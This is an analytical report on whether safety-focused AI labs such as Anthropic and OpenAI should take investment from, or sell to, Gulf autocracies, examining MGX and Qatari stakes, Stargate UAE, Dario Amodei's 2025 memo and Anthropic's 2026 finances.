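# Commercial survival and complicity: how safety-focused AI labs should weigh authoritarian customers and investors

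## Which labs, governments and deals are in question?

Safety-focused AI labs are companies that build some of the most capable AI systems and say that reducing the dangers of AI is a main reason they exist. Their work needs enormous amounts of capital, and some of the largest pools of capital belong to governments that voters cannot remove. Several labs have taken money from such governments, and some also sell to them. Whether they should is partly a factual question about how labs fund themselves and partly a question about complicity, which means moral or legal responsibility for contributing to, or taking part in, a wrong that someone else commits. The party that commits the wrong, called the principal wrongdoer, is usually a government in these cases.

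### The labs

The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies able to build them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI are frontier labs.

To train a model, a lab runs vast amounts of text and other data through many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers. Many experimental runs never become products. Once a model is on sale, producing each answer, which is called inference, also uses computing power, so a lab needs more chips as it gains customers. The chips sit in data centres whose electricity demand the industry now measures in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Labs also have to commit to computing capacity early. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic orders capacity well before it expects to use it. *Founder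 control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's filing for its share sale showed $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a safety-focused lab. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholder returns. Anthropic's stated purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) considered this more significant than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation or Google's old motto "Don't be evil", and suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of it.

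OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to make advanced AI benefit everyone. Google DeepMind's founders were talking about the dangers of AI when few others in the field did. Their lab now belongs to Alphabet, whose other businesses can fund it, so it has less need of outside investors. Critics dispute how much safety drives any of the three labs. Their stated aim is enough for this report, because only a company that claims such a mission can use it to justify taking a government's money.

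### The governments

In this report, an authoritarian state is one whose rulers cannot lose power in free elections and which restricts speech, the press and opposition. The states that matter most here are the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar and China. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, classes all four as "closed autocracies", the least democratic of its four regime types, where voters choose neither the chief executive nor the legislature in real multiparty elections. Freedom House, an American nonprofit, rates all four "Not Free". Qatar scores highest, with about a quarter of the available points.

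The decisions labs now face concern the Gulf monarchies, which are American security partners with large state-owned investment funds, plentiful energy and a stated aim of becoming AI powers. China serves mostly as a comparison, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there, and Anthropic also turns away companies under Chinese ownership.

The human rights records of Saudi Arabia and the UAE make those decisions hard. In October 2018 Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in the kingdom's consulate in Istanbul. A US intelligence assessment released in February 2021 concluded that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi. The crown prince has denied ordering the killing. In the UAE, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that text messages sent to the human rights campaigner Ahmed Mansoor in 2016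 contained links that would have put spyware on his phone. Emirati authorities arrested him the following year, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison over his online posts. In July 2024 another Emirati court handed down 43 life sentences in a mass trial of activists and dissidents.

No AI lab was involved in any of this. The Mansoor case is still uncomfortably close to a lab's position, because a foreign company made the spyware. Critics raise the same question about security agencies in democracies. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, points to American uses of AI in intelligence, in war and against ethnic minorities.

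### Two directions of dealing

A financial tie is a deal in which the lab receives money from the state, as when a sovereign fund buys shares. A supply tie is a deal in which the lab provides the state with access to models, custom systems or local computing power. Customers also pay the lab, so a deal counts as a supply tie if it lets the state do something it could not do before, or could not do as well.

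The difference between investment and supply matters morally. A shareholder gets a claim on profits and perhaps some influence over the company, but the shares themselves do not help anyone read a dissident's messages, as a model might. Supply ties also vary widely and can be sorted into four kinds.

| Kind of supply tie | What the lab provides | Why it needs separate treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial access | Subscriptions and model access for firms and individuals | The product is much the same as elsewhere, and the government's critics can use it too |
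| Civil government services | Models for permits, schools, health care and other administration | The state is the user, and ordinary administration can also serve to reward and punish |
| Security or military work | Models or custom systems for police, intelligence services or armed forces | The path from the product to an abuse is shortest |
| Data centres in the country | Computing power on the state's own territory | The hardware stays within the state's reach and could serve any of the other uses |

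Government and commercial deals overlap. A national oil company is both a business and an arm of the state, and one contract can cover a school, a ministry and a bank.

### The money: MGX and Qatar in Anthropic

Anthropic's best-known dealings with the Gulf are financial. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended seeking investment from the region in a 2025 memo to staff, and two state-linked shareholders have since become repeat investors.

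One is MGX, a technology investment company in Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the UAE's seven emirates. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) traces its purchases of Anthropic shares. MGX already held a stake when it co-led a $30 billion funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion. It joined the next round, of $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion, and reportedly bought more when Anthropic went public in November 2026. An MGX spokesperson put the company's paper gain at about $20 billion, based on the first day's closing price.

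The other is the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign fund, which manages more than $580 billion. It joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025 and both of the later rounds that MGX joined, as Darasha reports in *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. Darasha doesn't give the size of the holding. The same article lists GIC, Singapore's sovereign fund, among the co-leaders of the $65 billion round. It is unclear whether GIC counts as an authoritarian investor, since V-Dem has classed Singapore as an autocracy that holds elections, while Freedom House calls it "Partly Free".

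These stakes carry little formal power. Zinner, working from the company's prospectus, explains that a single share held by Anthropic's founders carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, and all ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9 percent. That vote fills only three of the seven board seats, and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four. So MGX and the Qatari fund could not outvote the founders even with every other ordinary shareholder on their side. Any influence they have must come another way, most plausibly from the lab's hope that they will invest again.

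Biddle objects to the stakes for a different reason, which is inconsistency. In May 2026 Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI and that authoritarian governments such as China's must not. The paper did not mention that Abu Dhabi owns part of the company. This objection would hold even if MGX never cast a vote.

OpenAI also takes money from MGX. *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's 2nd board meeting of 2025* (Abu Dhabi Media Office, 2025) reports that the board endorsed an additional major investment in OpenAI, at a valuation of $300 billion. According to Varghese, MGX later co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round and has also invested in xAI and in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. With holdings in three competing labs, MGX looks like an investor in the whole industry, so its Anthropic stake is hard to read as an endorsement of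 Anthropic's approach to safety.

### Who controls MGX and G42

The Abu Dhabi council that directs the emirate's AI strategy announced MGX in March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. Mubadala is a sovereign investor whose shareholder is the Government of Abu Dhabi, according to *Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak*, the Milken Institute's profile of its chief executive. G42 is a nominally private AI and cloud-computing group in which Microsoft bought a minority stake in 2024. MGX also manages money for others. Varghese reports $49 billion of investor commitments to its first fund, so some of the money MGX invests may not be Abu Dhabi's own.

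Control is easier to establish than ownership. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president, chairs both MGX and G42. The National's *Sheikh Tahnoon holds talks with US venture capitalist David Fialkow* (2026) identifies him as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's national security adviser. He also chairs the AI council, which Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, says is responsible for AI policy, research, infrastructure and investment for the emirate. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026) says he also oversees sovereign wealth.

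Sheikh Tahnoon, the official in charge of the UAE's national security, is also an active chairman of MGX, an important shareholder in two frontier labs, Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026 he led the board meeting at which MGX reviewed its part in Anthropic's latest funding round and the revenue growth of both labs, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026).

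Khaldoon Al Mubarak runs Mubadala, is vice-chair of MGX and sits on the boards of G42 and ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company. He also heads the agency that advises the president on strategy, according to his Milken Institute profile. A lab that takes money from MGX and sells to G42 has a financial tie to one and a supply tie to the other, but much the same people are behind both deals.

### The supply: OpenAI in Abu Dhabi

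OpenAI has gone furthest in supplying a Gulf government. In May 2025 it announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi and a clear example of the fourth kind of supply tie. G42 agreed to build the site, and OpenAI and the American software company Oracle agreed to operate it, with Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank as further partners.

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, and OpenAI signed four agreements. The fullest description is Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), which reproduces the text of the UAE's state news agency and so gives the buyer's account.

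The government agreement is described in the most detail. Abu Dhabi is translating a defined set of its regulations into a form that software can process, so that OpenAI's models can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. Each assessment cites the rule behind it, and officials make the final decision. The first pilot is already running at the emirate's agriculture and food safety authority and covers food imports. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a similar description, based on an official statement. This is a civil government service and one of the mildest examples of such a deal.

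Two of the other agreements are for commercial uses, though the customers are state-owned. ADNOC will use OpenAI's models across its operations, including in investment and commercial decisions. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) identifies the product as Frontier, OpenAI's platform for coordinating AI agents. Mubadala will use AI to analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risk. It is also a founding partner of one of OpenAI's investors.

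The remaining agreement is the hardest to classify. For five years, OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will jointly promote the use of OpenAI's models in "government, enterprise and education" across the UAE. That covers ordinary commercial access and civil services, but it might cover more, since the official text neither names nor excludes any government agency.

As the parties describe them, none of the four agreements involves security or military work. G42's chairman is the national security adviser, which alone does not show that any security service uses the models, but does mean that OpenAI's main local partner answers to the person who would have most use for them. The ADNOC and permit projects also run on chips inside the UAE, so these deals already combine the fourth kind of supply tie with the first two.

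Al-Monitor reports that OpenAI signed its deal while pursuing a very large funding round with help from Middle Eastern investors. A lab that wants a government's investment has an obvious reason to accommodate that government as a customer, though the timing does not prove that either deal was a condition of the other.

### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia is building a national champion, Humain, which develops data centres and AI products. The kingdom's sovereign fund set up the company in May 2025, with Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. According to *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI* (Martin, 2026), its chief executive, Tareq Amin, is betting that the kingdom can join the United States and China as an AI superpower.

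Humain's early partners were mostly suppliers of hardware and computing, including Nvidia, AMD and Amazon's cloud business. In November 2025 xAI joined them with a plan for a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. These are data-centre supply ties, and xAI's involvement shows that a Gulf government can find a frontier AI partner outside the three labs whose safety missions this report considers.

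## What is the argument for taking the money?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the fullest case for taking Gulf money in a memo to staff that WIRED published in July 2025. He said the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, and conceded that this would enrich "dictators". "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote.

The plan reversed Anthropic's earlier position. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, recalls that Anthropic had declined Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. An Emirati firm did buy some Anthropic shares, but the seller was FTX, a bankrupt crypto exchange that had held about 8 percent of the lab, so Anthropic received none of the money. Under the new plan, Gulf funds would invest in Anthropic directly.

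### The July 2025 memo

Amodei began with the amount of money involved, estimating the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more". He wrote that without it, "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier". Anthropic might still keep up without Gulf money, so the strength of this argument depends largely on how much harder that would be.

He then said that any investment would be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that no Gulf state gained leverage over the company. A fund that buys shares on those terms does not get a custom model, a promise to build in its country or a say in which customers the lab accepts.

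The limits are based on a distinction between money and the AI supply chain of chips and data centres. Tangermann reports in *So Much for Ethical AI* that Amodei thinks it is dangerous to hand that hardware to authoritarian governments. A government can take over a data centre on its own territory and run whatever it likes on the chips, including military systems. A minority shareholder has no such power over a data centre in another country.

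Amodei called serving the Middle East commercially a "pure positive", provided that Anthropic builds no data centres there and enforces its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with its models. That leaves the usage policy to deal with any ministry or police force that wants an account. "Pure positive" looks too strong, because a model that helps an Emirati student with chemistry can also help an official write propaganda, and only enforcing the policy can prevent the second use.

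Amodei also raised objections to his own plan. Investors could gain soft power through "the implicit promise of investing in future rounds", which would make their other requests harder to refuse. He worried that the largest sums might be hard to get "without agreeing to some of these other things". A lab could start with a purely financial deal, plan its spending around the investor's money, and then find that the next, larger cheque comes with a request attached. The repeat investments by MGX and the Qatari fund fit this pattern, but they aren't evidence that either has asked for anything besides shares.

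Amodei went ahead because of the competition. He described a "race to the bottom" in which companies gain by getting ever closer to Gulf governments. Kurko points out that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang accompanied President Trump on a tour of the region in May 2025, and that Anthropic was absent. Since nobody had stopped the race collectively, Amodei argued, Anthropic was "stuck with it as an individual company" and had to make up some of the lost ground "while remaining less objectionable". That standard depends on what competitors do. If OpenAI and xAI build data centres for Gulf governments, Anthropic can go some distance in the same direction and still be less objectionable than they are.

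The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes the memo's best-known line, in which Amodei wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a hard principle to run a business on. He is right, because no company with publicly traded shares could follow it. But so broad a rule is easy to reject. A lab could run a business on a narrower one, such as not courting investment from governments that imprison people for their opinions, if it were willing to give up that money.

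### The argument in five premises

Amodei did not set out his reasoning as a formal argument. It appears to need five premises:

1. The lab needs the money. Without it, the lab is noticeably less likely to stay at the frontier.
2. The lab's presence at the frontier makes AI safer.
3. The deal adds little harm to what would happen anyway.
4. The limits on the deal will hold, including when the investor or customer comes back for more.
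5. No better option exists, such as other investors, a smaller budget or a slower pace.

Amodei focused mostly on the need for money and the limits on the deal. He assumed that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes AI safer, which is understandable in a message to people who work there. But an AI company with no interest in safety could also truthfully say that $100 billion would help it keep up. That benefit is a moral reason to take the money only if the world is better off with Anthropic in particular at the frontier.

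The argument that no better option exists is weak. Anthropic already had rich backers, including Amazon and Google, according to the financial news site Benzinga's coverage of the memo. Amodei would need to show that they and other investors could not supply the money, or would do so only on much worse terms.

Needing the money also makes it harder to keep the limits. If Anthropic badly needs Gulf capital, Gulf investors can hurt the company by holding back, which is the leverage Amodei wanted to deny them. Its limits are credible if it can easily walk away, but it is then harder to see why the money justifies the moral compromise. The argument is strongest when the money helps a good deal but the lab could still manage without it.

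### Weighing the gain against the harm

A simple formula captures this weighing. It is a reconstruction, and Amodei's memo contains no such calculation:

Accept the deal if Δp·V > (1 − r)·H + E

Δp is the gain in the lab's chance of staying at the frontier, and V is the good it does by staying. H is the harm that the deal assists. Replaceability, r, is the degree to which the same harm would occur anyway because another supplier would step in, from 0 if none would to 1 if one certainly would. E is the damage from weakened standards, including the soft power that worried Amodei. The formula rests on the disputed moral assumption that a lab may discount a harm because a rival would have assisted it.

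Suppose that staying at the frontier does 1,000 units of good, while the deal helps cause 50 units of harm and does 5 units of damage to standards. The units are arbitrary, since only the proportions matter.

| Δp | r | Gain: Δp·V | Cost: (1 − r)·H + E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 20 | 10 + 5 = 15 | Accept |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 10 | 10 + 5 = 15 | Refuse |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 20 | 25 + 5 = 30 | Refuse |

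The lab should accept a deal that raises its chance of staying at the frontier by two percentage points if a rival would very probably step in otherwise. It should refuse if the money adds only one point, or if the money adds two points but a rival is only 50% likely to step in.

The answer reverses if Δp falls to 0.015 or r falls to 0.7, with the other numbers in the top row held fixed. Nobody can estimate a company's prospects to within half a percentage point, so two honest people could reach opposite conclusions about the same deal. At most, they can use the formula to find out which number they disagree about.

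Δp depends on the lab's alternatives to Gulf money. If a lab could raise the same sum elsewhere by selling its shares at a slightly lower price, Δp covers only the benefit of the better price, which may be close to nothing. A lab that compares Gulf money with no money will overstate the case for the deal.

Amodei's worry about soft power belongs in E, and it may be the largest item there. The deal that passed had a gain of 20 and an expected harm of 15. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the investment eventually draws the lab into a supply deal with a net harm of 40, the expected harm rises from 15 to 23. That exceeds the gain, so the lab should refuse. A lab can easily overlook this risk because the supply contract doesn't exist yet.

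V is a bigger problem, because some people at safety-focused labs believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, and they may set V far above 1,000. If V is 100,000, a gain of 0.02 percentage points is worth 20, which is enough to justify the same deal. Almost any deal that brought in useful money would then pass, including many that Amodei rejects.

His opposition to Gulf data centres makes sense only if H can be enormous too. He evidently thinks it can, since his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* refers to the need for democracies "to avoid being overpowered by authoritarians". If H can be that large, both sides of the formula include catastrophic stakes, and a lab cannot count only those that favour the deal.

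When a state merely buys shares, H is less obvious. The clearest candidate is the wealth the state gains, such as MGX's paper profit of about $20 billion on Anthropic. But MGX also owns parts of OpenAI and xAI, and might well have earned a return there on any money Anthropic turned away. So r is probably high for the enrichment of Abu Dhabi, which helps explain why Amodei could regard it as tolerable.

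### OpenAI's case for partner states

Amodei sees the money as the benefit and the connection with the government as a drawback. OpenAI defends its Gulf deals by presenting that connection as a benefit, on the grounds that a country that builds on American AI is not building on Chinese AI.

OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024), a paper promoting investment in American data centres, makes an early version of the case. OpenAI wrote that $175 billion in global infrastructure funds was waiting for a destination and would flow either to US-backed projects or to China-backed ones that entrench autocracy, with "no third option". But according to a footnote, the total counts infrastructure funds that invest in energy, telecommunications and utilities, so the money could also go to projects unrelated to AI, such as a wind farm in Spain. In its later economic blueprint, OpenAI nonetheless described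 the $175 billion as "awaiting investment in AI projects".

In May 2025, OpenAI put the argument into practice with OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offered to help governments build data centres at home, provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT and raise a national start-up fund (OpenAI, 2025). Partner countries would in turn invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and so help pay for American infrastructure. The company wanted ten partnerships in the first phase. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) quoted OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, on the coming choice between democratic and autocratic AI. It also noted a commercial motive, which is that OpenAI's investments will be hard to recoup without global expansion.

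OpenAI's examples of what makes AI democratic include "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control". Its first partner was the UAE, a closed autocracy. Under the agreement described in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the Emirates would host the Abu Dhabi cluster, invest in American data centres and become the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". OpenAI described the wider initiative as "rooted in democratic values". That is not true of the UAE if it means that people living under a system can hold its operators to account. OpenAI seems to mean only that a company in a democracy builds the models and writes the rules for how they behave.

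Those rules limit what a partner government can change in ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), localisation may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". OpenAI also forbids using its models for persecution or mass surveillance in any country. If local law requires ChatGPT to omit something, the user should see a notice giving the type of information omitted and the reason. In a separate security policy for the programme, OpenAI promised that nobody would get access to its models without its direct approval and that it would assess the risks of each new model before deploying it.

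All of this concerns the models rather than the chips, which are the subject of Amodei's objection. If Abu Dhabi fell out with OpenAI, it could lose access to the models and still have a very large data centre on its territory.

OpenAI was more guarded in its July 2026 principles for national security partnerships, which acknowledged that some American allies and partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". OpenAI wrote that strategic alignment may matter in such cases but should not be decisive by itself, and that it will also consider human rights, oversight and the risks of the particular use. The principles cover police, intelligence and military work, so they do not apply to work for a permit office or an oil company. But OpenAI does concede in them that choosing American AI is not enough to make a government an acceptable partner.

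To fit OpenAI's case, the formula would need another term on the left for the benefit of keeping a state away from Chinese AI. The size of that benefit depends on who would otherwise make the deal. OpenAI's deal made a difference if the UAE would have turned to a Chinese supplier, but its contribution is close to zero if the UAE would have turned to xAI or Google and used American AI anyway. So OpenAI cannot argue both that another American company would have taken the contract and that its own deal kept the country out of China's orbit.

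The partner also has to stay aligned with the United States after it has the technology. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns that without effective governance and continuing American leverage, the Saudi and Emirati projects could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned". A government can also use both countries' models, with American ones in one ministry and Chinese ones in another.

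### The charge of a double standard

Anthropic's policy paper against authoritarian AI did not mention the company's Emirati shareholder. Writing in The Intercept in June 2026, Biddle described this silence as part of a "double standard on authoritarianism" and judged the company "as calculating and ethically flexible as any of its competitors". A year earlier, The Decoder had found a similar contrast between the memo and Amodei's statement that democracies must "set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives.

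Strictly speaking, those two positions are compatible, because a minority shareholder with no control over a lab does not set the terms for anything. They conflict only if investment brings influence, and Amodei feared that it might bring a little.

In the memo he also anticipated the accusation of hypocrisy, complaining that the media are "always looking for" it. He replied that a company may seek a ban on a practice and still engage in it when the ban fails.

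The reply is sound for many practices. A candidate who wants to cap political donations can go on accepting large ones while her opponent does, because refusing them alone might lose her the election and would leave the system as it was. But a factory owner who campaigned against child labour and lost would not be justified in then hiring children. Amodei, who calls the Gulf deals a race to the bottom, must think they are more like the donations. Someone who believes that no company should enrich a repressive government will think they are more like child labour, and that the failure of a ban does not justify them.

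The reply would also permit more than Amodei wants. The American government supported OpenAI's data-centre project in Abu Dhabi, so anyone who hoped to keep such projects out of the Gulf has lost that fight too. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could now build a data centre there itself. Amodei ruled that out in the memo, presumably because he thinks local data centres do serious harm and selling shares does not. His defence against the charge of hypocrisy therefore depends on premise 3, that the deal adds little harm.

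The careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours offers a related defence in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026), which concerns a different dispute, over Anthropic's resistance to demands from the Pentagon. It argues that someone can favour a general rule and still see that it would produce a harmful result in a particular case, and that weighing the two "isn't hypocritical". Amodei did weigh them in a message to his staff, but Anthropic's policy paper gave readers only the general rule. A sentence disclosing the Emirati stake would have dealt with that part of Biddle's complaint and done the company very little harm.

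## Does a safety-focused lab need this money?

The first premise, that the lab needs the money, can mean several things. Without Gulf capital, a lab might go bankrupt, survive but lack the computing power to keep up with its rivals, or keep up but grow more slowly, leaving its founders, staff and other investors somewhat less rich. Slower growth alone would be a poor reason to enrich a dictator, so the argument depends on a real risk of bankruptcy or of falling behind.

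Anthropic's finances are the easiest to check because the company had to publish them before selling shares to the American public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, and an amended version with results for July to September a week later.

### Anthropic's finances in 2026

Anthropic has used only about $10 billion, in net terms, of the money it raised from investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total raised at $141 billion and the amount on hand at $131 billion. Amazon alone has invested around $8 billion since 2023, according to Fortune (2026). PitchBook (2026) gives a lower total of $126.8 billion raised by the middle of the year. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, but that includes a credit line as well as cash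 and short-term investments.

The business also comes close to covering its own costs. The figures below come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
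| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity ordered years ahead, and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year is mostly an accounting effect. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, attributes $72.4 billion of it to non-cash charges. Anthropic had raised money through notes that holders can exchange for shares, and as the shares became more valuable, the company had to record a larger debt. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same six months.

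Al-Monitor's *What Anthropic’s record $81 billion IPO means for Gulf investors* (2026) reports that Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion in its public offering, the most of any in history, and another $26 billion in a separate private placement. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, shows existing shareholders selling only about 3 percent of the shares on offer, so nearly all of the money went to the company. Together with the earlier balance, the proceeds would give Anthropic roughly $235 billion before fees.

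### The risk of bankruptcy

Anthropic could still fail, because it has promised to pay far more than it owns. Rijo puts its commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, at about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades. Mowshowitz, working from the version filed a week earlier, counted about $800 billion.

Anthropic's customers have promised to spend much less than Anthropic has committed to pay for compute. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80 percent of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little notice. In June, Anthropic had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. If demand fell sharply, it would still owe money for data centres it could not fully use.

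Gulf investment offers little protection against that. If Anthropic paid the $895 billion in equal instalments over twenty years, it would owe about $45 billion a year, so an extra $20 billion from Gulf funds would cover a little over five months. The actual payments will be uneven, but only customers can pay bills of this size. Anthropic told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

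The commitments are also weak evidence that the lab needed Gulf money, because a lab decides how much to promise based partly on how much it can raise. With less capital, Anthropic would presumably have signed smaller contracts, which would have made bankruptcy less likely but falling behind more likely.

### How much of the capital came from the Gulf

Neither MGX nor the Qatar Investment Authority appears to have disclosed what it paid in each round, but it is clear which rounds they joined. Zawya lists the Qatari fund's investments, Varghese lists MGX's, and *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026) describes the March 2025 round.

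| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Gulf state funds known to have joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | None |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Qatar |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX, Qatar |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, Qatar |
| November 2026 (share sale) | $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion privately | About $1.5 trillion | MGX |

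By a rough estimate, MGX paid about $7 billion for its Anthropic shares, assuming it made its whole paper profit of about $20 billion on shares bought in February. At the first day's closing price, 17 percent above the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion, or 4.6 times its February valuation. Later share issues had diluted earlier holders by about 13 percent, so a dollar invested in February had become about four dollars.

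A dollar invested in May had become about $1.70. To make $20 billion on that round alone, MGX would have had to invest about $29 billion, nearly half the round. That is hard to believe of a fund that neither led nor co-led it. Assuming an even split between February and May, the estimate is about $11 billion. Cheaper shares bought earlier would lower the estimate, and shares bought in November would raise it.

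There is no comparable profit figure for Qatar. 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026) describes MGX as one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic shareholders, so Qatar is unlikely to have invested several times as much as MGX. $20 billion is a reasonable guess for the two funds together, and $50 billion would be a very high one.

The next table takes that money away, on the pessimistic assumption that nobody else would have bought the shares.

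| Gulf money removed | Share of the $141 billion raised | What would remain of the $131 billion on hand |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 7% | $121 billion |
| $20 billion | 14% | $111 billion |
| $50 billion | 35% | $81 billion |

With $50 billion less, Anthropic would still have had about eight times as much money as it had used up in its whole history, even before the share sale. If Singapore counts as authoritarian, the amount to subtract is larger, because Temasek, a second Singaporean state investor, also joined the May round (GIC, 2026).

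### The risk of falling behind

A lab falls behind when it cannot get enough computing power at the right time, and cash solves only part of that problem. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $20 billion from Gulf funds would pay for about a year of this spending. That would matter a great deal to a lab short of cash.

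Anthropic was not short of cash. In the third quarter it had more than $100 billion in reserve, yet it was renting expensive capacity at short notice because it had not ordered chips early enough. More money in 2026 could not make up for orders it had not placed in 2025.

Unspent reserves can help a young company get a data centre built, because the builder wants evidence that its customer can pay for many years. But $111 billion would very likely be enough for any builder that would accept $131 billion.

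If Anthropic had refused Gulf money in 2026, the most likely effect would have been a lower share price. In May, investors paid $65 billion for about 6.7 percent of the company. If the absence of Gulf bidders had lowered its valuation by 20 percent, to $772 billion, Anthropic would have had to sell about 8.4 percent to raise the same amount. Existing shareholders would have owned slightly less of the company, but the lab would have had just as much to spend on chips.

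By November, even that discount looks too large. Investors ordered nearly seven times the number of shares on offer, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Gulf News. Investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction, but with so many willing buyers, Anthropic did not need MGX to buy more.

A small delay could matter much more if AI begins to speed up its own development. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to use its models to build better models, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. In the November amendment, Anthropic added that it "may imminently" reach the point at which AI dramatically accelerates its progress. A lab whose slower growth left it a month behind at that point might never catch up. Someone who believes this has a reason to care about every billion, but would still have to show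 that losing the Gulf billions would have delayed a company with so much unspent money.

### What Amodei could know in July 2025

Amodei wrote his memo before any of this happened, and he should be judged by what he could know then. Anthropic's revenue was only $386 million in 2024, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* gives its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) as $4 billion in July 2025. That summer the company reportedly told investors not to expect a full year of profit before 2028, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

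Some investors had doubts, too. Faisal describes how eccentric it seemed for Notable Capital, a venture firm that mostly backs young companies, to buy into Anthropic in March 2025 at a $61.5 billion valuation. Anthropic was trailing OpenAI, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek had just released its R1 model. The $100 billion that Amodei saw in the Middle East was more than investors had valued his entire company at four months earlier. It was reasonable to fear that a lab in this position might run short of money.

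Money also helps a lab more when it arrives early. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, or about 23 percent a month. If a smaller fundraising round had put the company one month behind, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have been about $13.8 billion instead of $17.0 billion. Investors pay for a record of growth, so the chips Anthropic bought in 2025 helped it raise money in 2026.

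This argument applies best to the September 2025 round, in which Anthropic raised $13 billion and Qatar was one investor among many. If Qatar supplied a tenth of the round, that was $1.3 billion, more than a quarter of Anthropic's revenue for the year. Anthropic could probably have done without even that much. Bloomberg had reported in July that the lab was seeking up to $5 billion, and the remaining $11.7 billion would still have been more than twice that.

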